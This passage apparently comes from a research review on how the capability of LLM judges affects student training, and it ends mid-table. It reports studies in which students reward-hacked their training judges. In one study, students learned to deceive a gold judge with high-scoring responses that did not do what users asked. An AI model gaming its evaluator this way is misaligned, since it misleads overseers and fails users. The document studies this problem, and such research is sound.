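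For instruction following, Phi-4 trained on 2,500 examples with critiques from a fine-tuned Phi-4-mini. Its average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.60% to a peak of 68.74% and was 68.69% when training ended. For reasoning, Qwen3-4B-Base trained on 129 science questions from GPQA with critiques from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Its average accuracy on 121 other questions rose from 38.22% to 42.67% by the sixth pass through the data, then fell to 39.26% by the tenth.

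The peak overstates the gain in reasoning because the researchers found it on the test questions. Accuracy also rose and fell between passes. Jin and colleagues suggest that weak critiques are a noisier signal for science questions, where every step of the reasoning has to be right. They did not train a student with a stronger critic, so their results don't show how much the critic's weakness limited the student's improvement.

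### When the student cannot use good feedback

Even a capable judge can't guarantee an improvement. In *FEEDBACK FRICTION* (2025), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and gave it the right answer to each problem, plus a worked solution where one existed, so that it had little left to work out. A student model attempted each problem up to ten times. After each wrong answer, the judge explained the mistake, and a filter removed the final answer from its explanation. The students were three of Meta's Llama models and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning.

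Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds, and every student levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached by using all the feedback. The best students stayed 15% to 25% below that accuracy on AIME and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA. Student models from 2026 may use feedback better than these ones do.

Detailed feedback from the judge helped, but not enough to close the gap. With it, Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the AIME problems, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. On GPQA, the gain was 10.6 points.

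Jiang and colleagues then used another model, o4-mini, to classify the problems that Claude 3.7 had not solved after ten attempts. Its classifications matched those of human annotators on 96% of a sample. The table gives the ranges across the two versions of the student.

| Test | Student did not use clear feedback (%) | Feedback was wrong or unclear (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 100 | 0 |
| GPQA | 85.7–100 | 0–14.3 |
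| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 71.7–72.4 | 25.0–28.3 |
| MMLU Pro (questions from many fields) | 62.8–64.6 | 28.0–30.8 |

These shares leave out the problems that feedback had already helped to solve. They also combine two kinds of failure, since a student may understand a comment but lack the skill to act on it. On multiplication with unfamiliar rules, for example, no student got above 20%.

Lack of skill can't be the whole explanation, though. On multiple-choice questions, students could avoid options the judge had already rejected, yet they often went back to the same one or two. When Jiang and colleagues sampled 25 answers at a time and discarded those that had already failed, accuracy rose but still fell short of the target. They found no link between this resistance to correction and the student's confidence, its familiarity with the topic or the number of reasoning steps.

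### When the judge lacks the relevant material

A judge can also fail because it can't see the material the response was supposed to follow. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) compares the same judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with that material ("informed") and without it ("blind"). Students revised their own responses on IFEval, question answering (HaluEval QA) and arithmetic (GSM8K). The table shows the share of requirements met or answers correct after one round. In the last condition, the student received perfect verdicts, which listed the requirements it had failed on IFEval and only marked an answer as wrong on the other tasks.

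| Feedback to the student | IFEval (%) | HaluEval QA (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84 | 77 | 88 |
| Blind judge | 70 | 73 | 85 |
| Informed judge | 88 | 78 | 86 |
| None, only told to revise | 87 | 74 | 69 |
| Perfect verdicts | 90 | 81 | 91 |

On IFEval, the blind judge's reports were much worse than no report. Students fixed about as many failed requirements with the reports (90) as without them (98), but they broke 331 requirements they had previously met, compared with 56 without the reports. In 185 of those 331 cases, the judge had reported a fault that didn't exist. The other 146 were side effects of changes the students made for other reasons. Over three rounds on a smaller set of responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85.1% to 73.1%, then 70.6%, then 68.3%.

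In the extreme case, the blind judge on IFEval was given only the response. In a more realistic version, it was also given the user's request, but without the requirements on format, length and wording. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 points. On question answering, the judge had the question and lacked only the source material. The loss was 3.7 points, about the same as when students revised without a report.

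The figures for students told only to revise suggest that part of the gain Jin and colleagues found on IFEval came from revision itself. A student can check its response against the instructions. On arithmetic, however, the same prompt led the student to turn 69 of 265 correct solutions into wrong ones.

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether a more capable judge could make up for the missing material. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the latter two from Anthropic, whether a source document supported each of 1,100 claims. All three scored between 0.13 and 0.17 on Youden's J without the document and between 0.55 and 0.59 with it. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini Flash, but without the document it still scored far below what all three judges achieved with it. The test measured how well the judges detected errors, and the researchers did not run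 the revision loop with Opus.

The findings warrant some caution because the researchers work for a company, Hosho, and recorded their predictions in a private repository that readers cannot check. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 32 met the thresholds they had set. The main comparisons on IFEval and GSM8K are more reliable because a program scored the revisions against fixed requirements or an answer key.

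### Dividing the shortfall

The IFEval results show roughly how much of the shortfall from 100% came from the judge, the student and the information supplied. Withholding the instructions from Gemini lowered the result by 18 points, from 88% to 70%. When Gemini could see the instructions, its own errors accounted for 2 points, since perfect verdicts raised the result only to 90%. The last 10 points were due to the student, which still failed some requirements after one round with a correct list of its failures.

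The judge's capability matters more when a correction takes more than rereading the instructions. On GSM8K, with Gemini as the informed judge, the student fixed 23 of about 35 wrong solutions but spoiled 29 of 265 right ones, so accuracy fell by 2 points. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the informed judge, accuracy rose by 5.7 points. On question answering, accuracy rose by 15.7 points with Haiku and 1.3 points with Gemini. Haiku's reports worked better than perfect verdicts on both tasks, which fits the four-step account, because the student learned from those verdicts only that an answer was wrong.

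The shares also depend on one another. The source material added 23 points on question answering when Haiku was the judge but only 5 when Gemini was, so extra information helps little if the judge can't use it. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the student accounted for most of the remaining failures because the judge already had the right answer. A judge in a self-improvement loop usually has to work out the answer itself. If it can't, it may not recognise that a response is wrong or be able to correct it.

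## Why judge capability matters most when judging takes reasoning

A judge can check whether a response keeps to a limit of 200 words by counting, without understanding the response. To check a proof, it has to decide whether each step follows from the earlier ones, and proofs usually leave out many of the reasons. Suppose a proof contains the step "7 divides ab, so 7 divides a or b". This is sound because 7 is prime. The same step with 6 in place of 7 is false, since 6 divides 2 × 3 but divides neither 2 nor 3. The two versions look almost the same, and a judge can tell them apart only if it knows the theorem about primes or finds a counterexample, which is part of the work of writing the proof.

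### Checking that repeats part of the solution

When a problem has a short final answer and no answer key, a judge can solve the problem itself and compare answers. For one such problem, let a be the probability that the judge solves it correctly. Let c be the probability that the judge's answer, when wrong, is the same wrong answer the student gave. The judge then accepts right answers at rate a and wrong ones at rate (1 − a)c, so its Youden's index on that problem is

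J = a − (1 − a)c

If the judge solves the problem 90% of the time, J is at least 0.8 for any c. If it solves the problem 40% of the time, J is 0.4 when it never shares the student's mistake (c = 0) and −0.2 when it always does (c = 1). A model that judges itself probably has a high c, because it tends to repeat its own mistakes.

Proofs have no short answer to compare, so the judge has to examine the steps, and small differences in judges' ability add up as proofs get longer. Suppose a judge rejects a proof if it marks any step as wrong, and every wrong proof has one faulty step, which the judge catches 80% of the time. The table shows J for two judges that differ only in how often they mark a sound step as wrong.

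| Steps in the proof | J if the judge objects to 2% of sound steps | J if it objects to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| 30 | 0.43 | 0.17 |

The weaker judge's J is 85% of the stronger judge's on short proofs but only 39% on long ones. The two judges might not differ at all when checking whether a response meets a word limit.

Judging a proof is in one respect easier than writing one, because the proof supplies the ideas and the judge only has to confirm that they work. *LemmaBench* (2026), a test built from newly proved results in research mathematics, gives this as the likely reason why mathematicians found its language model judge reliable. *TCS-BENCH* (2026) sets 300 proof tasks from research in theoretical computer science. The strongest system solved 71.0% of them, while the automated verifier agreed with human experts more than 90% of the time. This suggests that models can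 be better at checking proofs than at writing them, even at research level. But a judge can have high overall accuracy and still accept a large share of the wrong proofs. If 71% of the proofs were right, a judge that accepted every right proof and a third of the wrong ones would also be about 90% accurate.

*QEDBENCH* (2026) takes a less optimistic view, describing the standard ways of using a language model as a judge as scalable but too unreliable to separate valid reasoning from text that merely looks precise. It tests seven judges, including GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on advanced undergraduate and beginning graduate proofs in ten fields, from analysis to graph theory, with human grades as the ground truth. Evidence on this question is still limited. According to *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), most earlier tests of judges used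 elementary reasoning, and human grades are hard to replace for harder proofs.

### Questions the judge cannot answer

If judging repeats part of the solution, a judge should do worst on questions it would get wrong itself. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Free Labels* with 160 questions on business and finance and 40 on mathematics and reasoning. Financial professionals wrote the finance questions and a full reference answer to each, which took about an hour per question. Six models answered all 200 questions, and human experts judged whether each response was correct. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses on which the experts reached no clear verdict.

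Five of the models then served as judges. They could reason before each verdict, and the researchers took the majority verdict from five attempts. They measured agreement with the experts using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong responses, κ equals J. The table covers questions that GPT-4o, the strongest of the six models on the finance questions, had answered correctly, and separates them by whether the judge had also answered correctly.

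| Reference answer given to the judge | κ, judge had answered correctly | κ, judge had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Written by GPT-4o and verified as correct | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| None | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Deliberately wrong | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Without a reference, agreement was less than half as high on questions the judge had got wrong as on those it had got right. If κ equalled J here and the errors were random, a student would need about three times as many responses as with a perfect judge on the questions the judge had got right, and about 21 times as many on those it had got wrong. The errors were probably not random, though, since taking the majority of five attempts already removes much of the random error.

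The questions a judge gets wrong also tend to be harder, which might make responses to them harder to judge for other reasons. Giving the judge an expert's reference answer cut the difference between the two groups of questions from 0.34 to 0.17, so about half of the difference came from not having a solution. This may overstate the benefit of reference answers, because the experts had the same ones when they graded.

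A judge's own answer was a poor substitute for a correct reference. When GPT-4o compared two responses using its own answer as the reference, κ was 0.16 on questions it had got wrong. Published reference answers can also be wrong. The mathematics and reasoning questions came from a widely used benchmark with reference answers by GPT-4, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 reference answers were wrong or used invalid reasoning. With a correct reference, Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better than GPT-4o did without one, so supplying the correct solution can matter more than the size of the judge.

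Judges do not always follow a reference, however. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with different ones and told judges to grade against the replacements. Judges often failed to do this when the reference contradicted what they had learned in training, and larger models had the same problem. In a self-improvement loop, this could help if the reference is wrong, but a mistaken judge may also ignore a correct reference that was supposed to correct it.

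The models in *No Free Labels* date from 2024. Current models would answer more of these questions correctly and should also judge these responses better. But students of the same generation also improve, so the problems they still need to learn are increasingly ones that are also hard for the judge.

### Repairs the judge could not have made

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, looked for the same pattern in corrections. They took OpenAI o3's answers to 500 difficult requests, many of them about code, mathematics or logic. Google's Gemini 3 Flash made four damaged versions of each answer, one by reversing a cause and its effect, one by deleting an essential detail, one by swapping one name for another and one by inverting a condition. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the 2,000 damaged answers,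 once with a comment explaining the fix and once without.

To measure a judge's accuracy on pairs with a known right verdict, the researchers used the 574 cases in which Qwen3-8B fixed the error with the comment but not without it. The revision made with the comment should win each of these pairs. Gemini 3 Flash preferred it 87.7% of the time when Gemini had been able to fix the same error unaided, and 72.2% of the time when Gemini had needed the comment. If a tie counts as an error, its error rate more than doubled, from 12.3% to 27.8%.

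The connection is real but far from complete, since the model still recognised most of the repairs it couldn't have made alone. Difficulty may again explain part of the difference, because an error that is hard to fix may also be hard to see in someone else's answer. Krumdick and colleagues tested how much of the loss could be recovered by giving the judge the solution, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not.

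The table compares judges of different strength. It shows how often each judge preferred the repaired answer when only the revision with the comment had fixed the error.

| Model that wrote the revisions | Same model as judge (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 67.6 | 80.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.4 | 54.6 |

A stronger judge helped by 13 points on errors that were too hard for Qwen3-8B, but made no difference on errors that were too hard for the larger Gemini 3 Flash. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute this to the distance between student and judge. The errors too hard for Qwen3-8B were often easy for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while those too hard for Gemini 3 Flash were hard for both Gemini models. In a self-improvement loop, a somewhat stronger judge may therefore add little if it has the same weaknesses as the student.

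The judge's difficulty may not come only from being unable to solve these problems. When the researchers showed a judge an original answer next to its damaged version, it preferred the original in 96.6% to 99.4% of pairs, depending on the type of error. The error was almost the only difference between the two answers, so comparing them revealed it. Two independent revisions differ in many places, and the judge has to find the difference that matters. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the judge favoured changes in style over repairs to the content. Judgments that take reasoning therefore partly depend on finding the fault, even when the judge would recognise it on sight.

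Gemini 3.1 Pro checked which revisions had fixed the error. Its labels agreed well with those of human annotators on the planted errors (κ = 0.81), but much less on a further set of real conversations (κ = 0.24). The judge preferred the repaired answer only 34% to 54% of the time in those conversations, but these lower figures deserve less weight because the check was less reliable there.

### Training with judges that reason

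These studies measured verdicts without training a student on them. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained students with two kinds of judge. A reasoning judge writes out its thinking before it gives a score, while a non-reasoning judge gives the score immediately. The experiment had four stages:

1. The gold judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored responses to a broad mix of user requests from 0 to 9.
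2. Qwen3 models learned to predict these scores from about 164,000 examples. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned only the scores. The reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them by 1 − (difference from the gold score)² ÷ 81.
3. Three students, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO on one judge's scores for up to 1,200 steps. Their requests had played no part in training the judges.
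4. The gold judge scored the students' responses to 1,000 further requests at intervals during training.

The gold judge's scores defined quality throughout. When a student's score from its training judge rose while its gold score fell, the training judge was not scoring that student's responses as the gold judge did. Comparing the two scores is the usual way to detect reward hacking, in which the training judge's scores rise without a matching rise in real quality.

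All the models trained with non-reasoning judges showed severe reward hacking by the end of training. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, while their gold scores rose at first and then fell. Larger judges generally raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it. Neither did a penalty for drifting from the starting model, tested at four strengths.

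In this experiment, a more capable non-reasoning judge raised a student's peak performance and delayed the decline that followed. A developer could benefit from the higher peak by stopping training there, but would need a gold judge to find it, because the training judge's scores keep rising past the peak.

Judge size still mattered when the judges reasoned. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the students' gold scores rose throughout training, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and much faster after that. With the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the scores peaked and then declined, though they peaked higher and declined less than with the non-reasoning judge of the same size.

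### How much the judge reasons

Liu and colleagues also varied how long the judge reasoned. They trained 8-billion-parameter judges on reasoning from gpt-oss-120b set to low, medium or high effort. The table shows how closely the judges agreed with the gold judge on 738 examples, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is scaled here so that 0 means chance agreement and 100 means identical scores. Tokens are words or fragments of words.

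| Reasoning effort | Agreement | Average length of reasoning (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.88 | 43 |
| Medium | 85.99 | 200 |
| High | 89.34 | 982 |

Students trained with the low-effort judge earned high scores from it sooner than students trained with the medium-effort judge did from theirs, and they hacked the reward more severely. The medium-effort judge's students had better gold scores, especially Qwen2.5-7B. On average, neither group matched the students of the high-effort judge.

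The comparison may exaggerate the effect of thinking time. To make the training data comparable, Liu and colleagues kept only examples on which the gold judge gave the same verdict as it did at high effort. This left about 125,000 examples for the low-effort judge and 165,000 for the medium-effort one. The low-effort judge was therefore trained on fewer examples, and its data lacked those on which longer thinking changed the verdict.

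Longer reasoning also takes a lot of computation. The judge must evaluate every student response, and a reasoning judge can use at least as much computation on its verdict as the student used on the response. Liu and colleagues ran the students on four machines with eight processors each and needed another four machines for the judge. A full run took about 120 hours.

### Agreement did not predict training value

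The better judges did not agree more closely with the gold judge, so closer agreement does not explain the differences between students. The next table shows each trained judge's agreement alongside its students' results.

| Judge | Agreement | Students' gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.94 | Rose throughout |
| 8 billion, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.34 | Rose throughout |
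| 4 billion, reasoning learned without copying | 85.10 | Reward hacking |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned without copying | 85.99 | Reward hacking |
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.82 | Reward hacking |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Reward hacking |

The judge with the highest agreement in the table (89.72) failed to stop reward hacking, while students trained with a much smaller judge (85.94) kept improving as measured by the gold judge. Choosing the judge with the highest agreement would therefore have been a mistake here.

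The judge that scored 89.72 used a rubric that the gold judge wrote for each request. Rubrics raised the agreement of an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge from 41.73 to 60.90, but added only 1.9 points once the judge had learned from the gold judge's scores. Rubrics can make a small judge sufficient in some settings, but here they didn't replace reasoning when a student optimised against the judge.

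Agreement probably misleads because it is measured on a fixed set of responses from other models, none of which was trained to get high ratings from this judge. A student that is trained to do so moves towards whatever the judge overrates, including kinds of response that rarely occur in the test set.

In a smaller experiment with pairwise judges, these errors were far from random. The judge compared each response with the others to the same request, and the reward was the share of comparisons it won. This took about six times as long as scoring, so Liu and colleagues used only 8-billion-parameter judges and one student model, Llama-3.1-8B. The non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge on 90.0% of pairs and the reasoning judge on 94.8%. The student trained with the non-reasoning judge showed severe reward hacking, whereas random errors in 10% of verdicts would only have slowed its learning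 a little. The student trained with the reasoning judge reached very high gold scores.

### High scores by deception

When Liu and colleagues read the responses behind the rising gold scores, they found that the students of the reasoning judges had largely learned to deceive the gold judge, using tactics that earn a high score without doing what the user asked. They examined the Llama student of the 4-billion-parameter judge most closely, and the roughly 100 responses they inspected from it all used the same strategy. This student had hacked its judge too, in the ordinary sense of reward hacking, and the gold judge did not detect it.

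The training judges and the gold judge already had instructions to give very low scores to responses crafted to manipulate the verdict. Liu and colleagues then rewrote the gold judge's instructions to target this strategy, but the judge still failed to detect it.

The deception also worked on a judge that had no part in the experiment. On Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares responses with those of a baseline model, the same Llama student scored 89.6% on creative writing, between Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on harder requests about subjects such as software and mathematics, but the student trained with the pairwise reasoning judge reached 86.2%, again close to o3. The high scores do not mean that an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 had acquired the abilities of these much stronger systems. The two Qwen students scored lower, which Liu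 and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models.

### Capability, or the gold judge's own weaknesses

The high gold scores therefore don't show that reasoning judges teach students to write better responses. Better teaching may explain some of the slow early rise in scores, but we can't tell how much without a gold judge that resists deception.

Judges that learned to reason without copying the gold judge's reasoning make the result even harder to interpret. They also wrote out their thinking before each score, but their students fooled only the training judge. When an untrained Qwen3-4B judged with reasoning, its scores for its students rose quickly, but their gold scores improved very little. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning was essential. They suggest that detailed supervision of the reasoning process may be critical for training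 a judge.

A less favourable explanation is that a judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning may also copy its weaknesses, so a student that learns to deceive the copy can also deceive the original. A judge with different weaknesses would produce a student whose tricks fail on the gold judge, which would look like ordinary reward hacking. This explanation fits the results for both groups of reasoning judges, but the experiment doesn't test it. The difference matters for a self-improvement loop because, if this explanation is right, the judge that looks best is the one whose faults the evaluation is least able to reveal.

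The finding about size has firmer support, because the gold judge did detect the decline among students of non-reasoning judges. As those judges grew from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, their students reached higher peaks and declined later. We don't know whether a much larger non-reasoning judge would avoid the decline, and the reasoning judges went up to only 8 billion parameters.

The experiment by Liu and colleagues also can't show whether capability matters more on tasks that take reasoning, because they did not separate requests by how much reasoning a verdict required. The evidence that it does comes mainly from the tests of verdicts on questions the judge could not answer and repairs it could not make. In the programming experiments by Plesner and colleagues, a larger judge led to a higher reward, which fits the same pattern, but those experiments also lacked a comparison with tasks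 that are easy to check.

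## When a small judge is enough

A judge needs less ability when something else has already done the hard part of the judging. A judge working unaided has to work through the two discounts to decide whether a solution to the jacket problem is right. If it is given the criterion "the final answer is $54", it only has to find the number. Krumdick and colleagues saw this effect when they gave judges reference answers. A stronger judge therefore doesn't always train a better student, and a small judge can be enough if its task leaves out the steps it can't perform. However, whatever performs those steps instead can also get them wrong.

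### A student that writes its own rubrics

Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EVOLM*, argue that the content of a rubric matters more than the capability of the judge that applies it. Their method, EvoLM, uses the same model, Qwen3-8B, as the student and the rubric writer, with a different prompt for each role. The judge is the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which stays frozen. Training alternates between two phases of 50 steps each:

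1. The rubric writer produces one rubric for each prompt and the student writes eight responses. The judge scores every response against the rubric from 0 to 1, and GRPO trains the student on these scores.
2. The rubric writer produces eight rubrics for each prompt. The judge uses each one to score the same two responses, one of which should be better than the other. GRPO then trains the writer to produce rubrics that separate the two scores in the right direction.

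The second phase needs to know which response is better, but no person or outside model supplies this information. Instead, the method pairs a current response with one the student wrote 20 to 100 steps earlier, and assumes that the newer one is better. A rubric's reward is

0.7 × (score of newer response − score of older response) + 0.3 × format

where format is 1 if the rubric has a structure the judge can read and 0 otherwise. The assumption is reasonable while the student improves. If training goes wrong, the newer response is the worse one, and the method rewards rubrics that favour its faults.

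Li and colleagues trained the student for 500 updates on a mix of chat, mathematics, code and instructions with strict constraints, then tested it on twelve benchmarks. Eleven of these have answer keys or mechanical checks, so most of the results don't depend on another model's scoring. The exception is AlpacaEval, which tests open-ended writing.

### Judges of six sizes

To test how much the judge matters, Li and colleagues repeated the training with judges of different sizes from the same model family. The second column of the table shows how accurately each judge ranked responses on RewardBench 2, a public test of judges, using the rubrics from its own run. The last two columns give the student's average separately for the two coding benchmarks and the other ten.

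| Judge's parameters | Judge's accuracy (%) | Student, all benchmarks (%) | Student, coding (%) | Student, other ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 22.1 | 67.9 | 74.0 | 66.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 46.0 | 69.3 | 77.4 | 67.7 |
| 4 billion | 61.6 | 66.5 | 65.2 | 66.7 |
| 8 billion | 59.5 | 67.1 | 67.5 | 67.0 |
| 14 billion | 67.6 | 69.0 | 75.9 | 67.6 |
| 32 billion | 66.5 | 67.7 | 66.6 | 67.9 |

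Larger judges were generally more accurate, but the 1.7-billion-parameter judge produced the best student. Li and colleagues conclude that the quality of the training signal depends mainly on the rubric's content rather than the judge's capability. They suggest that larger judges may handle vague criteria better, which gives the rubric writer less reason to be precise.

The results show that a larger judge brought no clear benefit in this set-up, but they support the explanation less strongly. The small judge's lead comes entirely from the coding benchmarks, where scores vary with no clear relation to judge size. On the other ten benchmarks, all six students are within 1.2 points of one another, and the one trained with the largest judge is slightly ahead.

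The experiment also lacks a score for the student before training, so the similar results could mean that all six judges improved the student substantially or that none of them improved it much. Accuracy on GSM8K was between 95.7% and 95.9% with every judge. The smallest judge ranked only 34.0% of pairs correctly on JudgeBench, another test of judges, yet its student finished within 1.4 points of the best. Random guessing would rank half the pairs correctly, so the 34.0% probably counts ties as errors, but it still suggests that this judge could do very little to improve a student. Gupta and Joshi report that some Qwen models also improve when their rewards are random, so a good final score doesn't prove that the judge's verdicts were informative.

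Changing the judge also changed the rubrics, because each rubric writer trained with its own judge. Separating the two effects requires varying one while keeping the other fixed. Li and colleagues varied the rubrics while keeping the 1.7-billion-parameter judge. The student averaged 66.7% with rubrics from GPT-4.1, 67.5% with rubrics from an untrained Qwen3-8B, and 69.3% with EvoLM's rubrics. This 2.6-point range is about the same as the 2.8-point gap between the best and worst judge sizes, so the figures don't show that the rubrics' content matters more than the judge's size. Outside coding, the averages for all three sets of rubrics were between 67.7% and 67.8%.

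In tests that measured the accuracy of verdicts without training any students, both the rubrics and the judge's capability mattered. On RewardBench 2, the 8-billion-parameter judge was 39.7% accurate with untrained rubrics, while the 1.7-billion-parameter judge was 46.0% accurate with trained ones, so good rubrics can more than make up for a smaller judge. But the larger judge reached 62.4% with the same trained rubrics, so capability still mattered.

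A judge's accuracy was again a poor predictor of how well its student performed. Skywork-RM-V2, a reward model that gives a score without a rubric, was 86.4% accurate on RewardBench 2, but its student averaged 59.7%, the lowest of all the methods compared. Adding more small judges didn't help. Students trained with panels of five judges, each with 1 to 4 billion parameters, averaged 66.2% to 67.7%.

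### Putting the answer in the rubric

An example from Li and colleagues shows how a rubric can make a judge's task easier. The problem asks for the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. The answer is 144, the area of a square with sides of 12. The untrained rubric writer produced five equally weighted criteria, including one that the response correctly calculates the maximum area, which a judge can only apply if it knows that area. The trained writer based 80% of the score on whether the answer was 144, which even a very small model can check.

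The same change occurred across a set of 100 prompts. The share of criteria that included a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%, while the share that were only short labels, such as "Keyword Frequency", fell from 21.9% to 0.3%. For example, the trained rubric for a writing task included the required keyword and how often it had to appear.

The rubric writer, which is nearly five times the size of the judge and has the same weights as the student, still had to work out that the answer was 144. On problems like this, EvoLM is therefore a form of self-judging, in which the student's own model solves the problem and a smaller model compares the answers. If the small judge compares answers correctly, the formula for a judge that solves the problem itself, J = a − (1 − a)c, still applies, but a is now the probability that the rubric writer gets the right answer, and c is the probability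 that the student's wrong answer matches the writer's. As with other self-judges, c is probably high.

A wrong rubric also affects all eight responses to a prompt. If the rubric for the jacket problem gives $52 as the answer, every response with $52 earns a high score and any response with $54 earns a low one. Wrong rubrics must have been rare on problems like those in the mathematics benchmarks, since the student solved about 95% of them. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about problems the rubric writer can't solve, where a stronger judge would be most useful.

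Li and colleagues attribute the more specific criteria to the training objective, which rewards any criterion that widens the difference between the two scores. But for questions with short answers, the rubric writer's prompt already includes an instruction to make the most important criterion a match with a particular value, with a suggested weight of 0.8. The rubric for the rectangle already included the value 144 after 100 steps, so the prompt probably explains much of the effect on mathematics problems.

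### What a second experiment found

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two models in a variant called RACE. It trains the student only on groups of responses whose scores differ enough to be informative. When different responses get nearly the same scores, RACE saves two of them to train the rubric writer. It switches between training the student and training the rubric writer when progress stalls, rather than after a fixed number of steps.

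RACE's rubrics also became more specific, with the share of criteria that included an expected value rising from 10.1% to 18.0%. Midway through training, the rubric for the rectangle gave two intermediate equations, y = 24 − x for the second side and A = 24x − x² for the area. A small judge can check a response's steps against these equations, as well as checking its answer, so it can give credit for partial progress without doing the algebra.

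The RACE student averaged 73.0% on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3% for EvoLM. Better rubrics can't account for all of this difference. When Chen and colleagues kept the targeted training of the rubric writer but trained the student on every group, the average fell to 70.8%.

Their rerun of EvoLM raises doubts about how much the named answers helped. In the rerun, the rubric for the rectangle required the correct maximum area without naming it, and 14.5% of criteria contained an expected value, compared with 19.3% in the original. Yet the student did just as well, averaging 61.0% in the rerun and 60.7% in the original on the five benchmarks with published scores for both. These include GSM8K, where naming the answer should help most, but not the coding benchmarks where EvoLM had its advantage. The scores may be similar because the student had little left to learn on these five.

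Specific criteria also didn't prevent scores from clustering near the maximum. In about 75% of RACE's groups, the judge gave all eight responses at least 0.8, and in 24.5% of groups it gave them identical scores. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the student having learned to satisfy every criterion, but a small judge that was too lenient would produce the same pattern.

A test with GPT-5.4 as the judge suggests that a rubric can limit even a very capable judge. Using EvoLM's rubrics, GPT-5.4 was 63.4% accurate on RewardBench 2. Li and colleagues measured 62.4% with an 8-billion-parameter judge and trained rubrics. If the two tests are comparable, moving from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters added over 16 points, but moving from there to GPT-5.4 added only one more.

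### When the rubric writer is weak

If the rubric replaces some of the judge's reasoning, the ability of the model that writes the rubric should matter more. Li and colleagues did not set out to test this, but in two experiments they trained the same student, Llama-3.1-8B, with rubrics from different writers. The table combines the results of both experiments. AlpacaEval appears separately because it is the only one of the benchmarks that tests open-ended writing.

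| Rubric writer | Student, all benchmarks (%) | Student, AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 42.2 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained alongside the student | 43.8 | 16.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.7 | 22.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with EvoLM | 46.9 | 18.4 |

The average rose by 4.7 points from the worst rubric writer to the best, more than the gap between judge sizes, although the students were different. When the untrained Llama model wrote the rubrics, the student almost never won a comparison on AlpacaEval. Li and colleagues describe this as severe mode collapse, in which a model's responses lose nearly all their variety. There is again no score from before training, but a result so close to zero suggests the student got worse.

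The trained Qwen3-8B writer's rubrics led to a higher average than GPT-4.1's, so the writer's general capability wasn't all that mattered. Qwen3-8B had learned which criteria the small judge could apply, while GPT-4.1 had no such training. GPT-4.1's rubrics still led to better open-ended writing.

### A student that judges itself

*Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained a student, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on questions about medicine and academic research. The judge was a frozen copy of the same model from before training. Each question came with its own list of criteria from the dataset, so the judge only had to decide whether the response met each criterion.

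The method also uses information that a verdict leaves out. Inside the judge, each word fragment of the response is represented by a list of numbers called an embedding. Grad2Reward calculates the gradient of the verdict's log-probability, which shows how the verdict's probability would change with small changes to each embedding. The contribution of word fragment t is

contribution = gradient for t · embedding of t

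where the dot means that the corresponding numbers are multiplied and the results added. A further step, the softmax function, turns the contributions into positive shares that add up to 1, and each fragment receives its share of the reward. If a response meets a criterion because of one sentence in a long answer, that sentence should get most of the credit.

On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the student scored 32.2% before training, 39.5% after training on the judge's verdicts alone and 44.5% with Grad2Reward. The student could therefore learn more from the judge than from its verdicts alone, because the judge's internal calculations also indicated which parts of a response mattered. However, Grad2Reward can't correct a mistaken verdict, because it only divides the reward set by the verdict among the parts of the response.

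Zhang and colleagues then replaced the student's copy with larger judges. The table shows the student's scores on all four datasets.

| Judge during training | HealthBench (%) | RaR-Medicine (%) | ResearchQA (%) | RaR-Science (%) | Average (%) |
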